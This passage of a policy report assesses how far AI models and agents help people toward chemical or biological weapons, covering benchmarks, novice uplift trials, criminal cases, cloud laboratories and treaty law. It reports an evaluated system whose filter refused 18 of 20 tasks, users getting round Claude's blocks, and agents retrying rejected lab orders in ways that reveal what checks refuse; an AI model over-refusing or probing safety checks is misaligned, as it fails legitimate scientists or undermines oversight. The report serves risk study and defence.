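The questions came from WMDP-Chem, the chemistry counterpart of the biology set that researchers used to test filtered training data. It has 408 questions on background knowledge relevant to chemical weapons and leaves out information too sensitive to publish. Beam did not write an answer or reason about the question first. The software calculated how likely the model was to continue with each of the four letters and took the most likely one:

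chosen answer = the letter ℓ in {A, B, C, D} with the highest log p(ℓ | question)

Beam chose the correct answer 62.4% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The other open-weight models in the comparison scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Reflection AI concluded that Beam's knowledge of chemistry was comparable to its competitors' and rated its chemical risk "Limited", also citing an outside evaluation.

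A multiple-choice test without tools is cheap to run and easy to repeat, and the model can't look up the answers. It can show whether a model lacks background knowledge or whether filtering the training data has removed some of it, but not how the model would perform with a search engine or synthesis software. It may also understate what a reasoning model knows, because the model has to choose a letter immediately.

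Reflection AI's biology results show that scores on written questions can be a poor guide to performance with tools. Beam ranked first of 13 models on written questions about human pathogens, with 61%. It came eleventh on a DNA-design task in which it could run code, passing 82% of its attempts while three models passed all of theirs. The exact ranks mean little, because the top five models on the written questions were within one percentage point of each other and the design task used only ten DNA sequences. Still, there was no reason to expect from the written test alone that Beam would place near the bottom on the design task.

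The problem is greater for open-weight models because their users choose their own tools. Reflection AI acknowledges in its discussion of hacking tests that a stronger harness could significantly raise an agent's score.

Reflection AI's "Limited" rating also differs from a rating below High at OpenAI. Reflection AI asks whether its model adds materially to the risk from comparable open-weight models, while OpenAI asks whether its model can help a novice create a known threat. A model could meet OpenAI's definition of High and still count as Limited if several competitors were equally capable. Comparing a model with its competitors helps show whether one more release makes a difference, but it doesn't measure total risk, which can keep rising if every developer matches the last one.

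A developer can learn most by running the same harmless chemistry tasks with and without tools and reporting both scores. Readers also need to know which tools the agent had, which websites the testers blocked, how long each attempt could run and whether the model still had its refusal training. STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, calls for a description of the model version, its safeguards and the methods developers used to bring out its abilities. A full description of those methods would list the tools.

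## Trials that compare AI help with ordinary internet search

OpenAI gave ChatGPT agent a High rating without definitive evidence that it could help a novice do serious harm. The most direct way to get such evidence is a randomised trial. Researchers divide similar people into two groups by chance and set them the same harmless task, which needs some of the skills that a dangerous project would need. One group has the internet, and the other has the internet and an AI system. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out much more able, so a large difference in success probably comes from the AI. Researchers often express the difference as a risk ratio:

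risk ratio = share who succeed with the internet and AI / share who succeed with the internet alone

A ratio of 1 means that the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubled the success rate.

Early public studies of human users dealt largely with written plans and finding information. Digi24, a Romanian news site relaying an article in The Guardian, describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students with no scientific training questioned chatbots about starting a pandemic. In under an hour, the chatbots had named four pathogens and given information about obtaining them. That is alarming, but such an exercise can't measure uplift unless other students try the same task with a search engine. RAND, an American research institute, published a red-team study in the same period, in 2024. A plan that looks good on paper can still fail when someone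 who has never worked in a laboratory tries to carry it out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran their trial in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of these tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a laboratory virus.

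The laboratory was fully equipped, but the participants' only laboratory training was in safety. They were given a goal for each task, worked out their own method and chose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Of the participants, 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff assessing the results did not know which group each sample came from.

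Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a risk ratio of 0.79. Nine successes are far too few to show that AI made success less likely, and two more in the AI group would have reversed the order. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

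Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates when they planned the trial, 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with AI. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

### Why a later estimate of 1.4 fits the main result

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helps at all at about 86%.

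The two results measure different things. The main one counts only people who completed all three core tasks, while the later one concerns a single task and includes successes that the main result leaves out. For example, a participant who grew cells well and then failed at the DNA work counts as a failure in the first analysis, but as one success and one failure in the second. The intervals are also wide enough for the two results to be compatible, since 1.42 lies well inside the first interval and 0.79 lies inside the second.

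Hong and colleagues chose the main analysis before the trial began but added the combined analysis afterwards. Researchers who choose an analysis late can settle on one that happens to favour an effect. Even so, the data make it unlikely that these models tripled novices' success at a typical task.

AI helped most clearly with growing cells. In the AI group 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding the others can upset the balance that random assignment created. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. This suggests that AI helps people start and make progress, even if few finish in eight weeks.

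For the DNA work, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

Hong and colleagues had expected participants in the trial to find growing cells difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge that people traditionally learn from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. It seems that watching someone do the work conveys some of the skill that written instructions leave out, and that novices could already learn this way without AI.

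Participants who used AI more did not do detectably better at growing cells. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model could have commented on a photograph of their cells. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. The way people used the models may partly explain why AI did not help more, and a more practised group might benefit more.

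### Larger gains on written and computer tasks

A second trial found much larger gains but involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology problems relevant to security. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered the written questions, alternating between AI and the ordinary internet. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and programming experience, worked on long design and coding tasks, usually one each. Across all the tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

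Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts working without AI on four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the experts, who had 15 to 30 minutes per question while the novices had ample time. The written results also come from only ten people, but each worked both with and without AI, so differences in ability between them are not mistaken for an effect of AI.

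Differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.42, because both trials included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The kind of task is a better explanation. A correct answer is enough to complete a written test, but someone in a laboratory must still carry out the procedure, notice when it goes wrong and try again.

Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. The novices must have asked poor questions, or rejected or altered good answers. A more autonomous agent would give its user fewer chances to make these mistakes, so it might produce more uplift than a chatbot with the same knowledge.

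Neither trial properly tested the effect of giving AI models tools. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the AI group could use Google's deep research agent, but at most once an hour and alongside other models. In the laboratory trial, participants could search the web themselves, and they did all the physical work by hand. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate what happens when developers add tools such as laboratory automation. They also mention Biomni Lab, a newer specialised system that makes fewer errors in analysing sequences, a task the participants' chatbots had done poorly. Every model in both trials is now over a year old.

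Anthropic had already run trials in which novices worked with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 on acquiring biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, these trials showed notable uplift and contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. But they note that earlier uplift studies had few participants, sometimes 8 to 10, and usually tested one model at a time. With groups that small, one unusually able person can change the result.

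Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, despite the models' safeguards. Hong and colleagues switched some safeguards off, so their trial measures how much the models could help rather than how much help the public products would give.

### The missing chemistry trial

All of these trials concern biology, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one for chemistry. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider pattern in which chemical risks get fewer evaluations than biological ones. They also note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

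The biology results apply only partly to chemistry. One difference is that a mistake in hazardous chemistry can injure the person who makes it. Hong and colleagues allowed unlimited attempts, so someone whose cells died could start again. A novice working with hazardous chemicals may get fewer chances to learn by trial and error. Good advice would then matter more than in biology, and confident but wrong advice would be more dangerous to the user.

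Chemistry agents can also use mature software, which accounted for most of their skill at specialised tasks in the ChemToolAgent tests. A trial that gave novices only a chatbot would leave out that software, so it could miss much of the uplift an agent provides.

Unlike microbes, chemicals do not reproduce, so someone who wants to do more harm needs more material and more equipment. An AI system that supplies information does little to help them get either. However, shops sell some poisonous chemicals for ordinary purposes, and misusing one takes no laboratory skill. A trial that tests whether people can make a compound would not measure this risk.

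A safe trial could ask novices to make a harmless compound. One group could use only the internet, a second could also use a chatbot, and a third could also use an agent with chemistry software. The number of people needed would depend largely on the task. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 80 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, but more than 400 per group to detect a rise from 5% to 10%. A small pilot could show whether the task was too hard, although pilot testing led Hong and colleagues to expect far more successes than their trial produced.

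### Suspects who consulted AI

Criminal investigations show how people accused of planning harm used AI, which controlled trials cannot do. But the investigations have no comparison group, and much of what the public knows about them comes from allegations.

The case closest to chemistry began in November 2025, when the Anti-Terrorism Squad of the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor from Hyderabad and two other men. Hindustan Times' *NIA files charge sheet in mass poisoning conspiracy case* reports that India's National Investigation Agency (NIA) accuses them of planning a mass poisoning with ricin for Islamic State. Ricin is a plant toxin listed in Schedule 1 of the chemical weapons treaty. The agency alleges that the doctor turned his home into a secret laboratory.

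Indago's *Disrupted ISKP Affiliated Ricin Plot in India* (2025) reports that the suspect followed detailed instructions from a handler and used search engines and ChatGPT to research materials and where to find them. If so, the handler had already supplied the method, and an ordinary search may have turned up much of the rest. Digi24 says it is unclear whether the AI tools' answers contributed to the alleged attempt.

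The doctor does not seem to have finished. Before the forensic results came in, an official close to the investigation told ThePrint (*Deadly recipe, unfinished plan*, 2025) that the process was incomplete and the purity of the product unknown, though the process "seemed to be perfect". A court refused the doctor bail in August 2026, saying that a medical professional must know how serious ricin is (Chavda, 2026, *અમદાવાદ*). When the agency filed its charges, IBTimes UK's *Bio-Terror Alert* noted that no court had yet tested them.

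In another Indian case, a car bomb killed 11 people near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025. Outlook India's *Red Fort Blast Probe* reports the NIA's allegation that one of the accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to research rockets and explosive devices, then helped to build and test some. The agency also says it recovered extremist manuals on explosives (Kumar, 2026, *Red Fort blast accused’s device held jihadist texts, alleges NIA*), and it believes the group arrived at its explosives by trial and error (Singh, 2026, *Red Fort blast*). By this account, the group had manuals, videos and months of practice as well as a chatbot, and the published allegations do not include anything that it learned only from the chatbot. The case is still before the court.

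In June 2026, police in Mumbai detained a man who allegedly handed out capsules of rat poison at a religious procession, describing them as painkillers. Free Press Journal's *Mumbai Muharram Poisonous Capsules Case* reports that he told police he had used AI tools to research the poison's effects. Kumar's Hindi report, *घर पर बहुत चूहे आते थे, आइडिया वहीं से आया*, says he had used Google for the same research. Police believe that at least ten people swallowed the capsules, and NewsX's *Who Is Fayyaz Premji?* says that two had formally complained of symptoms by the time police filed charges.

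He had bought the poison ready-made, so he didn't need a synthesis plan or laboratory skill. The effects of a common rat poison are easy to look up without AI. The alleged plan failed at the step of handing out the capsules in front of witnesses and police, and better chemistry would not have helped with that.

These cases show that suspects now use AI, as they use search engines and video sites, but they do not show that AI made any of the plots more dangerous. Chat logs could help to determine whether it did if investigators compared each AI answer with the information the suspect already had and with what a search would have returned. The selection of cases is also a problem, because people whom the police catch may be less careful than others, and someone who gave up after an unhelpful answer would probably never be charged.

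### Does AI mainly help novices or experts?

Everyone in the dispute agrees that AI makes information easier to get, but they disagree about whether a lack of information is what usually stops people. A RAND commentary argues that AI has lowered the barriers to engineering a pandemic. It opens with Rocco Casagrande, who brought test tubes to a White House briefing in 2023. He said a chatbot had helped him identify the ingredients in them. The demonstration impressed officials, but Casagrande is a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, so it shows what an expert could do with a chatbot.

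Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told The Guardian, according to Digi24, that AI can amplify existing expertise without removing the need for it. She was talking about researchers who use AI to find genetic changes that make a pathogen more dangerous. Digi24 also reports that experts see organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff as the more immediate risk. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University emphasises the role of practical experience in past state weapons programmes. Martin Pačesa of the University of Zurich argues that materials are the main constraint, and that AI would make little difference to someone who already had the materials and facilities.

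Anthropic's recent reports of misuse also involve trained people. In September 2026, the company described five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use Claude for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins. Some got around Claude's restrictions after it blocked their first requests. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the cases do not prove that anyone meant harm.

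Hong and colleagues suggest that experts might gain more than novices because they can ask precise questions, spot wrong answers and fit good ones into work already under way, while a novice may not know what to ask next. Their trial could not test this because it included no experts. Prior biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with growing cells, but the participants varied little in experience.

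Zhang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from their results, that more people can now get enough rare knowledge to attempt something harmful. Both sides could be right, because AI can help each person a lot without raising the total risk much. The total risk depends heavily on how many people try and how often they would succeed without AI, as the following invented figures show.

| Invented figures | People who try | Success without AI | Success with AI | Extra successes |
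|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, if a few would succeed anyway | 1,000 | 1% | 4% | 30 |
| Novices, if almost none would | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.3 |
| Experts | 10 | 40% | 60% | 2 |

AI multiplies the novices' chances of success by four in both rows, about the ratio Zhang and colleagues measured on written tasks. Novices account for nearly all of the added danger in the first row, and experts do in the second. Trials can estimate the ratio, but nobody knows the baseline chance of success for a real chemical weapon. An expert's success could also do more damage than a novice's.

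On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case about chatbots and laboratory work. The novices' gains in the laboratory were modest at best, and the ricin suspect had medical training and a handler. The sceptics' case is weaker for agents, because it depends partly on novices being unable to judge a model's output. An agent does some of that judging for them when it checks a structure with software, reads a robot's error message and corrects its plan.

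## Automated and remote laboratories

The novices in the Boston trial did all their laboratory work by hand, and nearly all of them failed to finish the core tasks. A robot could have done some of that work for them. It measures liquids accurately regardless of the user's fatigue or manual skill, and it can repeat a step 96 times without miscounting. When a language model writes the robot's instructions, the user also needs less programming skill. But the robot helps only with the steps it performs, and is little help to someone who can't tell why a mixture has turned cloudy.

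A laboratory robot acts on a wrong number at once, whereas a person who gets one from a chatbot may notice the mistake before acting on it. The robot may also return no error message, because it can carry out a bad instruction exactly as written.

An experiment at Carnegie Mellon shows how a statistical model can understate its own error. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, describes Claude-Light, a coloured lamp and a light sensor that anyone can operate over the internet. (The similarity to the name of Anthropic's model is a coincidence.) The user sends three numbers between 0 and 1 for the brightness of the red, green and blue light, and gets back ten readings within a second or two. Kitchin ran 20 experiments to build a statistical model of the instrument, then used the model to find settings that should give a reading of 10,000 in each of three colours. The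 model's estimated uncertainty for red was 84. When he tried the settings ten times, the red readings averaged about 10,430, missing the target by five times that uncertainty. Room light reaches the sensor and may explain part of the gap. The error is harmless with a lamp, but the same overconfidence about the temperature of a reaction could start a fire.

Automated laboratories also leave better records than a chemist's notebook. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta (2025), in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem*, point out that these laboratories record every action and all the data, which investigators can use as evidence. They add that intent may still be hard to prove if a person only wrote the initial instructions. An AI agent would make this harder, since it could have written the instructions too.

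### What agent-run laboratories can do

By 2026, developers had connected language models to most stages of laboratory chemistry. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation*, which covers work up to September 2026, lists systems that turn written procedures into robot instructions, schedule experiments and analyse the products. The systems include ChemAgents, in which several agents run a robotic laboratory, and AutoLabs, which corrects its own instructions.

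One of the best-documented results in the review comes from Chemma, a language model trained on 1.28 million questions and answers about chemical reactions. Its developers combined it with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. Working with chemists, the system found suitable conditions for a previously unreported reaction within 15 experiments, yielding 67% of the maximum possible product after purification. Chemists often run many more experiments to develop a reaction, so this is a useful saving, but it is a single case and people took part in it.

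According to the review, the language model should not get all the credit for such results. The optimiser picks experiments, ordinary software controls the machines, and instruments measure the results, so the performance should be attributed to the whole system unless researchers test it with parts removed. A safety test of the language model alone would also miss the effect of a better optimiser.

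Connecting a model to laboratory hardware no longer takes a large team. *From Knowledge to Action* (2026) describes 88 projects from a two-day hackathon in September 2025, of which more than 40 used agents. Only a few controlled equipment. In one, users steered a liquid-handling robot by typing what they wanted, and in another, the model could operate different devices, including 3D printers, through a common interface. These prototypes show that the connection is easy to make, but they don't show that it is reliable. The developers of two other projects considered it essential for a person to check safety-critical work before it ran.

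People still do a good deal of the work in even the most automated laboratories. Brockmann and colleagues write that users need laboratory experience to define what an experiment should achieve, improve it and foresee where it might fail. A person at the bench can check quality more often than a remote user can, and diagnose mistakes sooner. Some techniques have no suitable robot, and a better language model won't change that. Agents are already taking over part of the planning, however, as the Chemma case shows.

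### How a cloud laboratory handles an order

The first cloud laboratories opened in the United States and Britain, and others followed in China, Canada and Singapore. In 2022, The Guardian described a facility run by the American company Strateos, where magnetic conveyor belts carried samples between machines and robot arms lifted them into place.

Brockmann and colleagues divide an order into stages. The customer first creates an account, giving personal information, payment details and the name of a company or university, then designs the experiment in the provider's software. The customer either mails samples to the laboratory or uses materials it has in stock. While the robots work, many providers let the customer watch the data arrive and change the instructions. The customer then downloads a report, and sometimes the provider ships the products back.

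An agent could do much of this for a customer, because the work is writing instructions and reading data. The provider would then have a real customer who may not have read the order.

If the laboratory provider supplies the materials and the customer wants only data, nothing is shipped between them. Chemical suppliers and customs officers who might have questioned the customer's order never see it, and the provider may be the only outsider who does.

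### Is a monitored cloud laboratory safer?

Boiko and colleagues, who built Coscientist, thought a monitored cloud laboratory was safer than a machine simply connected to the internet, because the large providers screen and monitor their customers. They were not neutral, since their university was building a cloud laboratory on Emerald's platform at the time. Their argument is still reasonable, as a comparison of who controls the work shows.

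| | Monitored cloud laboratory | Privately owned automation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can see the instructions | The customer and the provider | The owner |
| Who sets the limits | The provider | The owner |
| Who keeps the records | The provider | The owner, if anyone |
| What equipment is available | A wide range, without buying it | Whatever the owner has bought |

The first three rows favour the cloud laboratory, because an owner who intends harm can switch off every check on a private robot, while a customer cannot switch off the provider's. The last row favours the private robot. Someone who already owns a robot would come under more scrutiny by switching to a cloud laboratory, but someone with no laboratory would gain access to equipment they could not otherwise use. Boiko and colleagues compared two ways of running an experiment, and their claim does not cover whether cloud laboratories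 increase the number of people who can run it.

The claim also depends on providers screening orders, and there is little public evidence on whether they do. Brockmann and colleagues report that publicity about the risks has led at least some providers to screen the types of experiment that customers order, but they do not say how many providers do this or how well it works. They also consider it unclear how far providers could verify a customer's address and affiliation. A lone attacker would probably find it harder to arrange a false identity than a government would, since a government could place orders through a genuine university.

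Screening the experiments is even harder. A listed chemical or toxin is an obvious warning sign, but Brockmann and colleagues see few other signs that a company could use, particularly when the work involves developing a new toxic agent. The instructions for legitimate drug research can look much like those for a hidden weapons project.

Providers' own publications do not settle the matter. Emerald Cloud Lab's public *Security Center* web page offers documents on access control, asset management, data management and similar subjects. Such policies mainly protect customers' information from outsiders, rather than preventing customers from harming others. Emerald may well screen its customers and prefer not to publish the details, since they could help someone avoid the screening. But if a safety argument relies on undisclosed checks, the public has to trust the company.

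RAND's work gives little evidence that screening is routine. A RAND commentary in November 2024 called for cloud laboratories to standardise robust biosecurity measures, which suggests that they had no common standard at the time. A RAND paper in April 2025 examined how remotely operated laboratories could help people who intend harm. Most of this debate is about biology. An American government framework for screening DNA orders even defines cloud laboratories only in terms of the life sciences, so a chemistry-only laboratory might fall outside the definition.

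*No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that exaggerating the present danger could alienate people whose help biosecurity needs. Brockmann and colleagues think a cloud laboratory could contribute only to the development and testing stages of a weapons programme. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone could use one for military-scale production unnoticed, though making small amounts would be less conspicuous.

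Boiko and colleagues are right that a cloud laboratory gives someone the chance to stop a dangerous order. They had less reason to assume that the provider would recognise one, especially if it involved a compound that isn't on any list.

### Proposing an experiment and permitting it

The organic synthesis review recommends separating capability from permission. The model can then propose an action but not approve it, so the laboratory depends less on the model's judgement. This works only if the agent can't change the rules or send commands to the machines by another path.

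The food-dye experiment from the start of this report shows how the checks work. Suppose the student has no plate reader, so the agent orders the measurements from a cloud laboratory. It asks the laboratory to put the sports drink and several dye solutions on a plate, measure how much light each absorbs, and rinse the plate with a cleaning solution.

The laboratory's software starts with the identity check, using the laboratory's records to confirm that the account belongs to the student and that the student's course has approved this kind of work. A statement by the agent that a supervisor has agreed would therefore not affect the result.

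Next, the inventory check confirms that the dye and the plates are in stock and that this account may use them. The drink is harder to check because it arrives by post and the laboratory has only the label to identify it by. The laboratory might accept samples only from approved institutions, or test them on arrival.

A third program looks up every pair of substances that will come into contact. The chosen cleaning solution gives off a toxic gas when it mixes with acid, and sports drinks are acidic, so the program rejects the rinse. The agent reads the reason, replaces the cleaning solution with water and submits the order again.

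Finally, the hardware check compares each number with the equipment's safe limits. The agent has asked for 350 microlitres of liquid in wells that hold 300, so the program rejects this request too. The agent lowers the volume and the experiment runs. A separate emergency stop can halt the robot if a sensor detects a spill, whatever the agent is doing.

None of these programs relied on the model to judge whether its plan was safe. Their results would have been the same whether the agent was careless, mistaken or working for a malicious user. Like ChemCrow's list check, they are also unaffected by how a request is worded.

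These checks have the same kinds of gaps as that list check. If the inventory had listed the drink without its acidity, the compatibility check would have approved the toxic rinse. An unlisted poison made from permitted materials in permitted amounts could pass all four checks, so a chemist still needs to review unusual orders.

Agents create a further problem because they retry rejected orders. ChemCrow kept revising its synthesis plans until the robot's software accepted them, which is what a user wants when a plan contains an honest mistake. But when an order is harmful, each rejection helps the agent work out what the laboratory will refuse. A laboratory could give detailed reasons only for technical faults, and have a person review an order after several safety rejections.

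Using a second language model as the independent check is tempting, since it can read any order and needs no tables. How much it adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first:

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses when the first has missed

If two models each miss 10% of dangerous orders and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous orders will get past both. If the second model is a copy of the first and sees the same information, it may miss nearly all the same orders, so the combined figure stays close to 10%. A table of incompatible chemicals also has gaps, but they are unlikely to be the same as the first model's.

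### How often agents use equipment safely

Most laboratory work involves no malice, and accidents are common even without AI. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*, cite 57 deaths and 227 serious injuries from accidental chemical releases in the United States between April 2020 and July 2024. These figures are not limited to laboratories, and Zhou and colleagues do not attribute the releases to AI. In their survey of graduate researchers at the University of Notre Dame, more than 10% regularly used language models to design experiments, and over 30% had at least moderate trust in the suggestions.

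*SafeScientist* includes tests of whether agents operate laboratory equipment within safe limits. It simulated 30 laboratory tools as functions, each with settings such as temperature and rules about which values or combinations are dangerous. It gave 120 tasks to an agent running on GPT-4o and also tested a monitor, a separate detector with knowledge of each tool's operating rules.

| Safe tool calls | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
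|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 43.3% | 50.0% |
| Malicious instructions | 5.8% | 47.5% |

With ordinary instructions, the agent broke a safety rule in more than half of its calls, although nobody had asked it to. The monitor raised the number of safe calls from 52 to 60 out of 120, which could be due to chance. With malicious instructions, the monitor made a large difference, but it only reduced violations to roughly the rate seen with ordinary instructions.

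The developers scored the calls with a fixed-rule program. The same program, placed between the agent and the tools, could have blocked every unsafe call it detected. This is good evidence for letting simple software make the final decision wherever people can write the limits as numbers. But real equipment has hazards that nobody has written down, and a simulation leaves out the smell of a leak or the sound of a failing pump.

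The project's headline result, a 35% improvement in safety, comes from a separate test that involved no experiments. The developers had different systems review the literature and write a paper for 20 risky biology tasks, and GPT-4o rated the safety of the results out of 5. Two earlier systems averaged 2.45, while SafeScientist averaged 3.30 without its request filter.

With the filter, the score rose to 4.83, but the system refused 18 of the 20 tasks, and every refusal automatically scored 5. The two remaining papers must have averaged about 3.3, the same as without the filter. The user means no harm in half of the benchmark's tasks, so a system that refuses nine out of ten tasks would turn away many of the scientists it was built to help.

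### What models know about laboratory hazards

*LabSafety Bench* uses multiple-choice questions and laboratory scenarios to test models' knowledge rather than their actions. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models that took the text-only questions, answering 86.55% correctly. When models had to list the hazards in a described situation, the best score was 67.85%. They did better at predicting the consequences of a particular unsafe action, where DeepSeek-R1 scored 85.85%.

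On average, models named 70% of the most common hazards in a scenario, but only 53% of the problems caused by improper operation. In one scenario about heating flammable liquids, GPT-4o repeatedly mentioned fire but left out burns and the effects of breathing the vapour. Chemistry was also one of the models' weaker subjects, behind biology and physics.

GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, scored highest at listing hazards, partly because it wrote longer lists. When Zhou and colleagues fixed the number of hazards each model could name, the larger GPT-4o overtook it. A longer list improves a model's score, but a reader given 20 warnings may overlook the most important one.

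These models all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The scores are still relevant to laboratories that run older or smaller models on their own computers. Zhou and colleagues also found that newer and larger models did not reliably do better on the scenarios, which is a reason to test a new model before trusting it with laboratory safety.

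### When looking up safety data helps

Retrieval ought to help prevent accidents. A model can't warn anyone about a substance it has no information on, but it can look it up in a safety data sheet, the standard summary of a chemical's hazards. In the food-dye example, an agent that had looked up the cleaning solution could have ruled it out without relying on the compatibility check.

Zhou and colleagues, however, found that most of the models they tested did worse when given text retrieved from safety sources, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When run inside ChemCrow, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored slightly lower on the multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues suspect that retrieved text, even when accurate, distracts the model from small details of the situation. They did not test this explanation directly, and a better search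 system might have found more useful passages.

A safety data sheet describes one substance, but an accident may depend on what else is in the flask, how much of it there is and whether the ventilation works. An agent can therefore quote the sheet correctly and still miss the danger. The quotation also makes the answer look well researched, so the user has less reason to check further.

Whether such an agent makes a laboratory safer depends on what people do with its answers. As an invented example, suppose a careful researcher notices 80% of serious hazards and an agent notices 68%. If the researcher makes a list first and then reads the agent's, and their oversights are unrelated, together they miss

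0.20 × 0.32 = 0.064

or about 6% of the hazards. If the researcher trusts the agent and stops looking, they miss 32%, which is worse than the 20% the researcher would have missed alone. The order of work matters here, because someone who reads the agent's list first may find it hard to think of anything that isn't on it.

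## The Chemical Weapons Convention and AI laws

Ordinary safety law covers most laboratory accidents, but deliberately making a chemical weapon breaks rules that come from the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty with 193 member states. Governments negotiated the treaty long before language models were connected to chemistry software, but its definition of a chemical weapon is broad enough to include new substances designed by an AI agent. The treaty is much less clear about what it requires of the company that supplied the agent.

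### Purpose and the lists

Article II of the Convention treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor (a chemical used to make one), as a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears on a list, unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement and protection against chemical weapons.

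Under the general purpose criterion, a chemical that someone intends for use as a weapon counts as a chemical weapon whether or not the Convention's schedules list it (OPCW, *What is a Chemical Weapon?*). The schedules only identify the chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. A list check like ChemCrow's therefore copies the Convention's inspection system and not its definition of a chemical weapon.

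An agent can't observe a user's purpose, but it can sometimes observe how much of a chemical the user wants. A tanker load of an industrial chemical makes sense for a plastics factory but not for a rented flat. A request to an ordering tool or a cloud laboratory includes the quantity, while a search query doesn't. Quantity is a poor guide to small attacks, though, because an amount that suits a research bench may be enough to poison someone.

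The Convention covers only part of hazardous chemistry. Explosives cause harm mainly by blast rather than toxicity, illegal drugs have their own treaties, and a student who causes an accident had no prohibited purpose.

### Users and suppliers of agents

Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the copy on the legal database PacLII, bans developing chemical weapons as well as producing or stockpiling them, and development can begin on paper. A request to an agent or a written plan isn't itself a chemical weapon, because the treaty's definition covers chemicals, munitions and certain equipment. How early a user commits a crime depends on national law, including its rules on attempts and conspiracies.

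The criterion also protects legitimate work. Urbina's team had a drug-discovery program generate toxic molecules solely to warn people about misuse. The same run could have started a weapons project if someone planning an attack had done it.

Ordinary poisons can also count as chemical weapons. If the allegations against the man in Mumbai are true, his shop-bought rat poison arguably became one when he decided to give it to people. National courts may read the law more narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a woman who had tried to injure a rival with irritant chemicals. It held that the American law implementing the Convention did not cover a local crime of that kind.

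Suppliers of AI agents are in a different position, because Article II covers equipment only if it was specifically designed for direct use with chemical munitions or devices. A general chemistry agent or a laboratory robot therefore falls outside it. The OPCW's public explanation is looser and counts dual-use items as chemical weapons when someone uses or intends them for that purpose, but the treaty's own wording is what binds governments.

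A supplier could still be liable for helping. Article I forbids states to assist anyone "in any way" in a banned activity. Article VII, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each state to make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the Convention forbids states to do. A company that knowingly kept serving a customer who was making a weapon would be in serious legal danger. It probably would not be if its general-purpose product was misused without its knowledge, because laws against assisting a crime usually require knowledge or intent.

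Each state also may not permit banned activity in any place under its control. A remote laboratory order can therefore concern two governments, the customer's and the laboratory's. But the Convention doesn't require suppliers to test their agents, check their users or keep records. Governments have to decide how much care a company must take to avoid accidentally helping with banned activity.

### The OPCW's work on AI

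In March 2026, the OPCW published a report by a working group of 15 experts from 14 countries, who had spent the previous year on the subject. The group expects agents to matter because they can pursue a broad goal for a long time and try several strategies in parallel with little guidance. Someone who combined synthesis-planning software with a remote laboratory could in principle get a complex molecule made without touching a chemical or a machine. Monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment would then reveal only part of what was happening.

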